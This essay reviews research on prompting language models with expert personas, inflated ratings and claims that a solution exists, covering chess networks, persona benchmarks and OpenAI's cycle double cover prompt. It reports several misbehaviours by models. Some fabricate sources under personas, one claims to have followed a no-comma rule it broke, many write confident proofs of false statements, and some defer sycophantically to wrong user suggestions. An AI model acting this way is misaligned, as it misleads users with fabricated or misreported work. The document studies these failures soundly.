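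In Lu's forecasting experiment, explicitly asking for fiction mostly produced worse forecasts, but the script prompt differed from the other prompt in several ways. A cleaner experiment would give a base model the same questions after claims of an IQ of 120, 140, 200 and 9000, and record both its accuracy and whether its answers read like fiction. If the argument is right, accuracy should rise with the claimed IQ at first, then fall when the answers start to read like fiction.

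### Asking a chess model for a higher rating

Chess ratings avoid the problem of false claims because they are calculated from game results. On the Elo scale, a 100-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, and a 400-point advantage to 91%. A model trained on rated games therefore has true labels, and researchers can have it play games to test whether it reaches the strength they asked for.

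Maia, a family of networks that imitate human chess players, has nine separate models for ratings from 1100 to 1900. A request for a 2500-rated opponent can only go to the 1900 model, which is a crude way of treating an excessive target as the highest one available.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, instead trained one model, Allie, on 91 million games with both players' ratings at the start of each. They represent a rating $k$ as a blend of two learned vectors, a weak one for 500 and a strong one for 3000:

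$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

If we request 3500, the formula gives $\gamma = -0.2$, so the vector is 1.2 parts strong and −0.2 parts weak. Training never used a vector like that, so there is no guarantee that it will make the model play above 3000, or even at 3000.

Ratings inside the range are more informative. Zhang and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of games in each 100-point band, so that weak players' games would not outnumber strong players'. They then tested four versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. They asked three versions to match each opponent's rating and the fourth always to play at 2500. One of the matching versions used a search procedure that looked ahead through possible continuations and searched more where a human would think longer. Its strength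 differed from its opponents' by 49 points on average and 95 at most. A 49-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 57%. Against opponents rated 2500, its strength was almost equal to theirs.

Without search, Allie matched its opponents' strength much less closely, including at the 2500 level. The rating label was true and the network had been trained on strong play, but strong players also calculate, and conditioning the network on a rating does not make it do so. This fits the earlier finding that choosing the right token requires foresight, as well as Karvonen's experiment, in which raising a chess network's internal estimate of skill helped little in games starting from normal positions.

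A chess network that receives a rating in a sentence instead of as a bare number still has to find moves at that level. *UniMaia* (2026) steers a chess network with sentences such as "You are an anonymous white player rated" followed by a number. The network generally predicts moves more accurately when the players are rated higher, which the paper attributes to strong players being more consistent. This higher accuracy does not show that the network can play at their level.

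Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, shows that a chess network's style is much easier to change than its strength. His network takes free-text descriptions of how to play, and asking it to castle queenside raised the share of games in which it did so from 13% to 94%. Badanin also trained a related network further on the games of Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's highest-rated player, and its rating against a chess engine went from 1890 to 1903. That gain is smaller than the margin of error of about 21 points that he gives for 2,000 games. Training on a player's games is a stronger intervention than naming him in a prompt, yet it did not transfer Carlsen's strength to the network.

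### Better than the players in the data

In 2024, however, researchers demonstrated that a model can outperform the people it imitates, an effect they called transcendence. As Zhang and colleagues and Badanin both summarize it, a network trained on human games can play better than the people in those games if it chooses its moves at a low temperature, without being conditioned on an inflated rating.

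Temperature controls how strongly the software favors likely moves. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability $p$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% make each of four different mistakes.

| Temperature | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| Near 0 | Almost 100% |

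The network acts like a vote among the players it learned from. The players often make mistakes, but different ones, so the best move still gets the most votes. The vote fails when a mistake is more common than the best move. If 45% of players fall for the same trap and only 30% find the best move, lowering the temperature makes the network choose the mistake almost every time.

People have already played every move chosen in this way, and only the unbroken run of sound moves is new. If players choose a sound move 90% of the time, only 1.5% of their 40-move games are free of errors, so very little data supports a request for a flawless game. Choosing the most popular move avoids this problem of return coverage because it needs good data only for each position. Value estimates do much the same in the two-branch task by working with single steps instead of whole episodes.

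A model trained purely to imitate can outperform every individual it learned from when their errors are independent. But the gain comes from how the software selects moves, which a user doesn't change by writing "you are the greatest player ever".

### How reinforcement learning moves the boundary

A model is also no longer limited by a fixed dataset once it can try things and find out whether they worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts online learning, where an agent takes an action and observes the result, with learning from a fixed log, where the agent cannot check its extrapolations.

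In the two-branch task, an agent that takes the right action 10% of the time gets ten in a row on the good branch once in ten billion attempts. If it learns from the points it earns at each step and raises that rate to 50%, it does so about once in a thousand attempts. At 90%, it does so in 35% of attempts, so a return that was effectively outside the original data is now common in the data the agent generates.

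Post-training on checked tasks works the same way. A correct proof or working program can earn a reward whether or not any human has written one like it. The process still needs some successes to start from, and it rewards whatever passes the check. But it is limited by what the model can find and the checker can confirm, which may be well beyond the best human examples.

Training may therefore have rewarded the models of 2026 for better-than-human work in some fields. This is most plausible in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. It is less plausible for historical judgment or long-range policy advice, where there is no quick check and much of the training signal comes from human opinion.

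The genre argument may weaken in those fields too. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game suggested an exceptional human player in 1990, but almost certainly came from a machine in 2022. As training text includes more good work by AI systems, a claim of superhuman quality will no longer necessarily suggest fiction. They consider this dangerous because a model predicting the output of a powerful AI system might predict the output of one with harmful aims.

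Even then, the claim itself may have little effect. Training on checked tasks rewards a correct proof whether or not the prompt calls the model a genius, so it shouldn't particularly tie the ability to that phrase. A model that can produce better-than-human proofs should do so when a user simply states the theorem and asks for a proof.

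## Measured effects of expert personas

A popular Reddit guide from June 2023 advised ChatGPT users to write "Act as a" followed by a role. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles on factual questions and found no reliable benefit, while other early papers reported gains. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that had used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of them had tested only OpenAI's models, and some had never run the same task without a persona, which made the reported gains hard to interpret.

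### Questions with known answers

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then ran a broader test, giving nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions on mathematics, logic and subjects from law to physics. Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task, as in "You are an expert in biology". A separate model wrote the others to suit each question, at three levels of specialization. For a question about the Minoans, the persona might be an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilization.

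Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none with the middle level of specialization. With the most specialized experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11%.

The expertise itself seems to have contributed little. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field, and each step toward the right field added an average of 0.2 percentage points. Each step in specialization added 0.8 points, but a specialized persona also contains a hint, as when "You are an expert in modular arithmetic" indicates which method the problem needs. One sample persona, for questions whose supplied text contradicts the facts, described an expert in using such text "even if it contradicts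 your prior knowledge", which nearly gives the rule for answering.

The most favorable recent results come from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, using prompts that combined an expert role with a request to think step by step. These prompts beat both the plain question and the step-by-step request alone in about two thirds of cases, by as much as 44 points.

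However, Khan and colleagues report only the best role and placement for each model and benchmark. They chose from six combinations for most models and 24 for GPT-4o-mini. If chance moves each score by about 2 points, the highest score among six equally good prompts will on average be 2.5 points above their mean, and the highest among 24 will be 3.9 points above it. Many of the reported gains are no larger than that, and the paper includes no significance tests.

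The 44-point gain is too large for this explanation, but it probably reflects a grading problem. Gemma3-12B scored 23% on five-option algebra questions without a persona, barely above guessing, and 67% with one. Yet it solved 86% of grade-school word problems without a persona. The grading program could fall back on the first acceptable letter it found in a response, so it may have misread many of the algebra answers given without a persona.

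### A name or a favorite color

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models details that should not matter, such as "Your name is Kai" or "Your favorite color is green". They tried twelve names and six colors and compared the worst result in each group with the result without a persona. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the most extreme case. The difference was significant, and usually a loss, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail.

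These figures describe the worst of several attempts, so they overstate the effect of a typical name. Unless the researchers corrected for this selection, chance alone could produce a significant loss in up to 14% of tasks with six colors and 26% with twelve names. The lowest figure, 14% for Qwen2.5-3B with colors, is therefore no evidence of sensitivity. The highest, 59% for Llama-3.1-70B with colors and for Llama-3.1-8B with names, is far above the chance level. A regression over all models and tasks also found that names and colors lowered accuracy.

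Larger models were no less sensitive to irrelevant persona attributes. Telling the model to ignore those attributes helped only the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, as did asking it to answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Smaller models did worse with either remedy.

If mentioning a favorite color can change a score, a change of a few points after "You are an expert" doesn't show that the model responded to the claim of expertise.

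### Recalling facts

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. These figures appear to be for a single model, Qwen2.5-7B.

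The scoring method helps explain why this result is worse than those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The models in *Principled Personas* wrote responses, from which a program extracted the answers. On MMLU, Hu and colleagues had the model write nothing and took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability as its answer. A persona that made the model more likely to open with a sentence could change those probabilities without changing the answer it would eventually have written. The scores look unreliable in one case, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing.

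The loss does not depend much on expertise either. Hu and colleagues also averaged each model's accuracy over all 12 of their personas, most of which were unrelated to the question.

| Model | No persona | Average of 12 personas | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
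| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The matching persona always scored within 3 points of the average one. For the social sciences and miscellaneous subjects, the matching persona was "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" rather than an expert. In this set of results, Qwen2.5-7B's entire loss came from those two groups of subjects, although the paper's summary reports losses in all four. Part of Llama's loss may come from removing its default instructions, because an empty system prompt (the slot for standing instructions) alone lowered its score by 4.4 points.

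The last two models in the table are reasoning-distilled, meaning their developers trained them on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On open-ended questions about reasoning, coding and science, they tended to score higher with any persona, and the matching persona helped little more than the others. Hu and colleagues suspect that any long, structured prompt triggers the habits the models learned from those solutions.

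### Gains in writing and refusals

Hu and colleagues argue that personas harm recall but improve skills that models learn from being trained to follow instructions. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. In their summary, they report gains in writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extraction (pulling information out of a text), the largest being 0.65 points for extraction. The full results for the three ordinary instruction-trained models are less consistent.

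| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Science | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |

Scores in humanities, mathematics and coding fell for all three models, but Mistral's scores also fell in every category the persona was supposed to help. Each score is based on only ten questions, so many of the smaller changes could be noise.

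Refusals of harmful requests increased more consistently. With a "safety monitor" persona, one model refused 70.9% of the requests in JailbreakBench, up from 53.2% (14 more refusals out of 79). Averaged over three safety benchmarks, the refusal rate rose in all three instruction-trained models. But the long version of this persona includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". This is an instruction to refuse, so the gain is weak evidence of what assigning an identity does.

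### Deeper answers that break more instructions

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, searched real users' chat logs for conversations in which the user had assigned a role, then made two versions of each request that differed only in the role. They gave both versions the same one to three added rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. A program checked the rules, and a language model graded most qualities of the answers from 1 to 5.

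The table shows six of the eight models. An answer counted as following instructions only if it obeyed every rule.

| Model | Expert depth, without → with persona | Followed instructions, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 75% → 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89% → 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89% → 59% |
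| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 85% → 56% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 77% → 52% |

Expert personas produced a statistically significant gain in depth in six of the eight models. Ji and colleagues count seven, but they include Llama, whose gain of 0.05 is not significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers did not get deeper, and they became less complete. Instruction-following scores fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models.

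One example shows what the graders meant by depth. A user asked for a framework and code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, its answer addressed the shortage of septic patients in the data and included a warning that the fluids doctors usually give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The added words supplied none of this knowledge, which the model already had but left out of the plainer answer.

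In another example, the same tendency led a model to break a rule. It was asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th-month" salary in German text, without using any commas. Without a persona, it gave just the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a usage note, which contained four commas. It also wrote that the pattern had no commas, as requested.

Models also invented more details when given personas. One model, given the role of a medical researcher, wrote a case study that it had refused to write without the role, and supported it with a made-up journal article. Among the Qwen models, the increase in unsupported details disappeared after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, so it may have occurred only because the answers were longer.

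Length also explains part of the gain in depth. For the Qwen models, the average gain was 0.97 points overall but only 0.46 among pairs of answers of similar length. The measured gain also depended on the grader. On 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model, it was 0.28 to 0.37 points with three graders but 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The graders also disagreed about whether the persona made answers more or less correct. However, human graders agreed well with the main model grader on depth, so the gain is probably real for the largest Qwen model, though smaller than the headline numbers. The loss of instruction following was measured by a program, so it doesn't require the same caution.

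Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, which tested a single older model, GPT-4o mini. They asked 1,140 questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and a language model graded the answers out of 5. A persona chosen to suit each question raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy changed little, from 4.05 to 4.01.

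The average over all qualities hardly changed either, but it rose from 4.38 to 4.40 for requests for advice and fell from 4.44 to 4.32 for requests to explain a concept. A doctor's caveats may help someone with chest pain, whereas someone asking how interest rates affect inflation mostly wants a clear explanation. The personas in this study explicitly encouraged professional terminology, so some loss of clarity is unsurprising.

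### Asking a model to know less

If a model treats a persona as evidence of how good its answers should be, an ignorant persona should make them worse. Testing this avoids the ceiling on many benchmarks. A model that already answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 percentage points from an expert persona, but it could lose far more from an ignorant one.

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) found that the assigned role hardly affected the accuracy of three small reasoning models. They tested six roles, from kindergarten student to university teacher, on 1,568 school exam questions ranging from elementary level to British A-levels.

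| Model | No role | Average over six roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 85.9% | 85.3% |

Results also differed by less than 1 point between roles. In the role of a kindergarten student, the Qwen model solved an Algebra II problem by substitution and chose the right answer. Two larger Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, were similarly unaffected by their roles.

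Explicit limits had more effect. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to answer "idk" to anything beyond their role, accuracy on questions above the role's level fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma and from 90% to 43% for Qwen, but only from 81% to 80% for OLMo. Since "idk" counts as a wrong answer, these drops mainly show that two of the models followed the instruction, and they aren't evidence that any model reasoned like a child.

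OLMo rarely mentioned its role while reasoning. When the researchers stated the role's limits and began the model's response with a reminder of its role, its accuracy on questions above the role's level fell to 25%. But its accuracy on questions the role should have been able to answer also fell, from 88% to 51%, so the reminder did not produce a believable student.

Claims of ignorance have a slightly larger effect on models that do not reason at length. In the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 0.7 points with each level of education in the persona, or roughly 3.5 points from "uneducated" to a graduate degree. Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur" in prompts for six models on three benchmarks, and scores fell in all 18 cases, by a median of about 4%. But they had selected the prompts that worked best with the word "expert", so almost any replacement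 was likely to score worse. Even replacing it with "top", which is also praise, lowered the score in 16 of the 18 cases, by a median of about 2%.

So personas raise or lower accuracy only slightly. Karvonen's chess network, by contrast, played far worse when he lowered its internal estimate of the player's skill. Apparently, either a sentence naming a role does not change whatever corresponds to that estimate in a post-trained model, or the model's training to answer correctly outweighs the change.

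### Style, distraction, length or competing instructions

A persona may mainly change how a model writes and which parts of its knowledge it includes. This would explain why answers become deeper and less clear while their accuracy stays about the same, and why a model can sound like a kindergarten student while solving algebra problems. Under the earlier test, which compares change with improvement, a persona that works this way does not condition the model on success.

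People and models that grade answers may overrate personas. When Hu and colleagues let Mistral-7B grade its own answers, it chose the one written with the mathematician persona in 68% of comparisons. But the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10 when a stronger grader scored the answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's tendency to favor longer, step-by-step answers, whether or not they are correct.

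Another possible explanation is that a persona harms accuracy simply because it is a distraction. The effects of names and colors support this, as does the similar loss in accuracy from matching and unrelated personas on MMLU. But distraction doesn't explain why "Your name is Kai" tends to lower accuracy while an equally short expert persona tends to leave it unchanged or raise it slightly. It also doesn't explain why answers gain depth.

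Prompt length has a smaller effect. The five-token persona lowered MMLU scores by 3.6 points and the long one by 5.3, so a few words were enough to cause most of the loss. Longer personas increased refusals more, but they also contained more instructions to refuse.

Competing instructions best explain the loss of instruction following. Adjusting for answer length left this loss almost unchanged. The largest losses involved rules about the body of the text, such as required words, forbidden words and word limits, while rules about titles and section labels suffered less. If the persona were simply distracting the model, rules about titles should have suffered as much as rules about forbidden words. But a model that tries to explain everything because it is playing an "analyst" can easily include a title and will still struggle to avoid commas. This also resolves an apparent conflict with Hu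 and colleagues, who report that personas improve formatting. Their grader rewarded answers that looked well organized, whereas Ji and colleagues checked whether answers obeyed specific rules.

The loss on MMLU is harder to explain. Llama-3.1-8B, which Hu and colleagues consider the most strongly trained to follow system prompts, lost 22 points, while Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4. This suggests that the persona competes with the task of choosing a letter, but the loss could also be an artifact of scoring by letter probabilities. The reasoning models in the kindergarten study, which could think before answering, lost less than 1 point with a plain role. To separate these possibilities, researchers could give the same models the same questions with an expert persona, an equally long irrelevant passage, and no added text, and score them both by letter probabilities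 and after they have reasoned. If the persona lowers accuracy only when the model has to answer immediately, the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer correctly.

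## Telling a model that a solution exists

Telling a model that a solution exists can help it even without improving its ability, because the claim gives it a reason to keep working. The best-known example involves the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points joined by lines. A cycle is a closed loop in the network, and a bridge is a line whose removal would disconnect two parts of it. According to the conjecture, every network without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each line exactly twice.

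Several mathematicians proposed the conjecture independently in the 1970s, and others later proved many special cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the full conjecture, and OpenAI published the instructions it had given the model.

### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* begins with definitions and the exact statement to prove. It continues: "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." OpenAI lists results that do not count, such as proofs for special kinds of network, reductions to other unproved conjectures and computer checks up to a fixed size. The model may look up standard theorems online, but it may not search for a solution, and it may not answer that the problem is open. It must work for at least 8 hours before considering giving up.

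Much of the prompt organizes the search. Up to 64 agents (copies of the model) work in parallel, and most do not learn which approach currently looks best, so they don't all converge on it. A coordinating agent keeps a list of approaches and marks one as blocked when it depends on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself. Other agents look for flaws in every candidate proof, using a checklist of likely errors such as circular reasoning or mistaking a path that repeats a line for a cycle.

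The instructions conflict on what the model should do if no proof survives checking. One passage allows it to report its best partial result and the exact remaining gap, but later passages forbid this and require a complete proof. If the conjecture had been false, a model that obeyed the later passages would have had no honest way to finish.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour, far short of the 8-hour minimum, although 64 agents can do up to 64 hours of work in one hour.

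### Why the assumption could help

People who write about a famous open problem nearly always describe it as open, so a language model learns to do the same, which is also the honest answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026), a model asked to prove an open conjecture offered some partial reasoning, acknowledged the gaps and did not claim a proof. That response suits a student who wants reliable information, but it cannot settle the conjecture.

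Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, describes most of OpenAI's prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the Scientific American article that quotes him, adds that many mathematicians have seen models avoid a hard problem by pointing to humans' failed attempts. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer some systematic evidence in *OpenFrontiers*, where they tested seven agents on 50 research problems, 40 of which had recently been solved. Without access to the literature, no agent solved more than 7 of the 40. They report that the frontier agents tended to give up on very hard problems before their time ran out.

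Suppose a model attempts a proof in a fifth of its runs and otherwise replies that the problem is open. That reply never produces a proof, so exact conditioning on success would eliminate it and multiply the success rate by five. The action-influence of this choice is 4, however small the chance that an attempt succeeds, compared with 0.0001 for the two nearly equal options discussed earlier. A claim that a solution exists can have the same effect if it stops the model from replying that the problem is open, even if it gives the model no foresight about the proof.

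*h1* (2026), a theorem-proving system, uses the same technique. Its instructions mention George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after arriving late to class and mistaking them for homework, and they tell the model to treat every target as solvable. They also forbid cheating, and the system writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People tell Dantzig's story because his problems turned out to have solutions, so although it is a good argument for persistence, it is poor evidence of how often persistence succeeds.

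A model that keeps working may also work on the wrong thing. *QED* (2026) lists failures that its developers saw in research-level proofs. Models skipped the hardest part of a proof while continuing with the easy steps, and sometimes changed the problem to make it easier. OpenAI's list of results that do not count directly guards against changing the problem.

### One success without a comparison

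We can't tell from the successful run how much the assumption contributed, because the same prompt also called for parallel agents, hostile checkers and persistence. The model was also new, and the problem may have been easier than its reputation suggested. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said the proof was "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". He suspects that a human would have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. If he is right, persistence was essential, but a program that restarts the model whenever it stops could also provide it.

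Bloom also points out that AI companies attack many problems and report only their successes. Suppose a company tries 50 open problems, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success without the assumption and a 10% chance with it. The chance of at least one success is 92% without the assumption and 99.5% with it. An announcement is therefore almost equally likely whether the assumption doubles the success rate or does nothing.

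To measure the effect, researchers would have to run the same problems under the same budget with and without the sentence. They would need about 430 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. At $300 per attempt, each group would cost about $130,000, which a large AI company could afford.

### Proofs of false statements

If a conjecture is false, it has no correct proof. Conditioning on success then means dividing zero by zero, as with the command for 3 points in the toy world, where no action earned 3. The model still generates text, and that text will probably look like a proof because text that follows a request for a proof usually does.

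Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often this happens. They used a language model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked and refined the results. For example, a problem that asked for all functions satisfying a certain equation became one that asked for a proof that a nonzero solution exists. GPT-5 gave a supposed proof of the false statement for 29% of the 504 altered problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70%.

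Models were usually more likely to do this when they could not solve the original problem. Among problems that required proofs, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original, but 47.7% when it could not. This suggests that the failure may be more common on open conjectures, which are hard for every model.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a later test in which researchers asked models to prove 87 false statements. They made the statements by altering claims from the abstracts of new research papers to contradict the published results. The table shows how often each model claimed to have a proof, alongside its accuracy on a separate set of research questions.

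| Model | Claimed to prove the false statement | Research questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally good at answering research questions, but Gemini produced many more false proofs. Mathematical ability therefore does not fully determine whether a model points out that a statement is false. The large difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that developers can reduce the problem quickly, so these rates may not hold for the newest models.

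Both tests asked for a proof in every case, so they do not isolate the effect of claiming that one exists. Petrov and colleagues also tested an instruction with the opposite aim, which asked models to check whether the problem was correct before solving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34 points, to about 36%. Most of the improvement across models came from answers that solved the corrected problem without explicitly pointing out the mistake. If asking models to check the statement can lower the rate this much, telling them that a proof exists could plausibly raise it.

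### How the claim's wording matters

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested which phrasings of a claim influence models most. They gave 14 models about 42,600 factual questions, along with a correct or incorrect answer suggested by the user in one of 21 phrasings. Without a suggestion, the models averaged 57% accuracy. A wrong suggestion lowered this to 28% when introduced with "we think" and to about 41% when attributed to an unnamed expert. Confident suggestions were more persuasive than hesitant ones. Users calling themselves experts changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

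The "we think" result may exaggerate the models' deference. The prompt then asked "What do we think the answer is?", and a model can answer that question literally by repeating the suggestion. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this phrasing may change the task. Still, their other results suggest that flatly asserting that a proof exists would influence a model more than the credentials of the person asserting it. OpenAI's wording is milder because it asks the model to assume that a proof exists rather than asserting it. The models in the study also answered in a word or phrase, without reasoning, so they had little chance to discover that a suggestion was wrong.

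When a model invents a solution to an unsolvable problem, its activations may lack the information that the problem is unsolvable, or they may contain that information without it affecting the answer. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to distinguish these cases in seven models, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. They trained two linear classifiers on each model's activations, one to predict whether the problem was solvable and the other to predict whether the response would treat it as solvable.

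One unsolvable problem was to count the license plates whose two letters must be both different and the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The first classifier correctly labeled the problem unsolvable, and the second correctly predicted that the model would answer it anyway.

Xiros and colleagues then told the models that the problem was very likely unsolvable and allowed them to answer accordingly. On unsolvable problems, this changed the second classifier's verdict alone in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, and the first classifier's verdict alone in 8% to 13%. Statements about solvability seem to affect mainly what a model writes, and to have less effect on what its activations indicate about the problem. If the same holds when a model is told that a proof exists, that statement could suppress a warranted objection.

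Xiros and colleagues did not test that direction. Given one solvable and one unsolvable problem, the first classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time for the best Qwen model but only 66% for Llama-3.1-8B. A contradiction in a license plate problem is also far easier to detect than the falsity of a famous conjecture.

### When the claim pays

A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of extra effort compares with the harm from false proofs. Suppose 70% of the conjectures a user submits are true. The model attempts a proof in 20% of runs when it isn't told that a proof exists, and in every run when it is. Attempts on true conjectures yield a real proof 10% of the time, and attempts on false ones yield a convincing false proof 50% of the time.

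| Share of all runs | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real proofs | 1.4% | 7% |
| False proofs | 3% | 15% |
| False proofs that pass a checker catching 95% of them | 0.15% | 0.75% |

Telling the model that a solution exists makes it produce five times as many real proofs and five times as many false ones, so without a checker the share of supposed proofs that are real stays at only 32%. The checker in the table accepts every real proof, and 90% of the proofs it accepts are real, whether or not the model is told that a solution exists.

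Let $v$ be the value of a real proof, $c$ the cost of accepting a false one, and $m$ the fraction of false proofs that the checker misses. Ignoring the cost of computing, the claim pays if

$$0.07\,v > 0.15\,m\,c$$

If a false proof does as much harm as a real one does good, telling the model that a solution exists is worthwhile as long as the checker misses no more than 47% of false proofs. That limit drops to under 5% if a false proof does ten times as much harm. A user who has no checker and cannot judge a proof should therefore avoid the claim, but a user with Lean can safely benefit from it, provided the formal statement matches the intended one.

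Using a language model as the checker is riskier. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B choose the best of its own four answers, which only reduced its rate of false proofs from 65.1% to 56.5%. The model often chose a false proof even when another of its answers avoided the error. OpenAI's hostile checkers had more specific instructions, which may have made them more reliable.

The example is optimistic because models also write false proofs of true statements. If 40% of attempts on true conjectures produced a false proof, the claim would raise false proofs to 43% of all runs. The checker could then miss at most 16% of those false proofs, even if a false proof did no more harm than a real one did good.

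An assumption that 70% of conjectures are true may also be slightly too high. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models worked on 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers and proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Of these results, 84% passed review by language models. If the counterexamples passed at the same rate as the proofs, about 59 of the 200 conjectures were false, which leaves at most 71% true.

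### Open problems under fixed conditions

A benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI avoids the assumption by asking models to prove or disprove each conjecture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped popularize. Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. The paper does not print the agent's prompt, but the task rules imply only that either the conjecture or its negation has a proof. Even that could be wrong, since the standard axioms of mathematics may not be enough to prove either one.

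Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. Announcements of individual proofs leave out success rates like these. The rates may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it.

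Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget. Epoch's software keeps the agent working until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so it enforces the persistence that OpenAI requested through instructions. Telling these agents not to give up could not have kept them working past their budget, although it might have changed how they used it.

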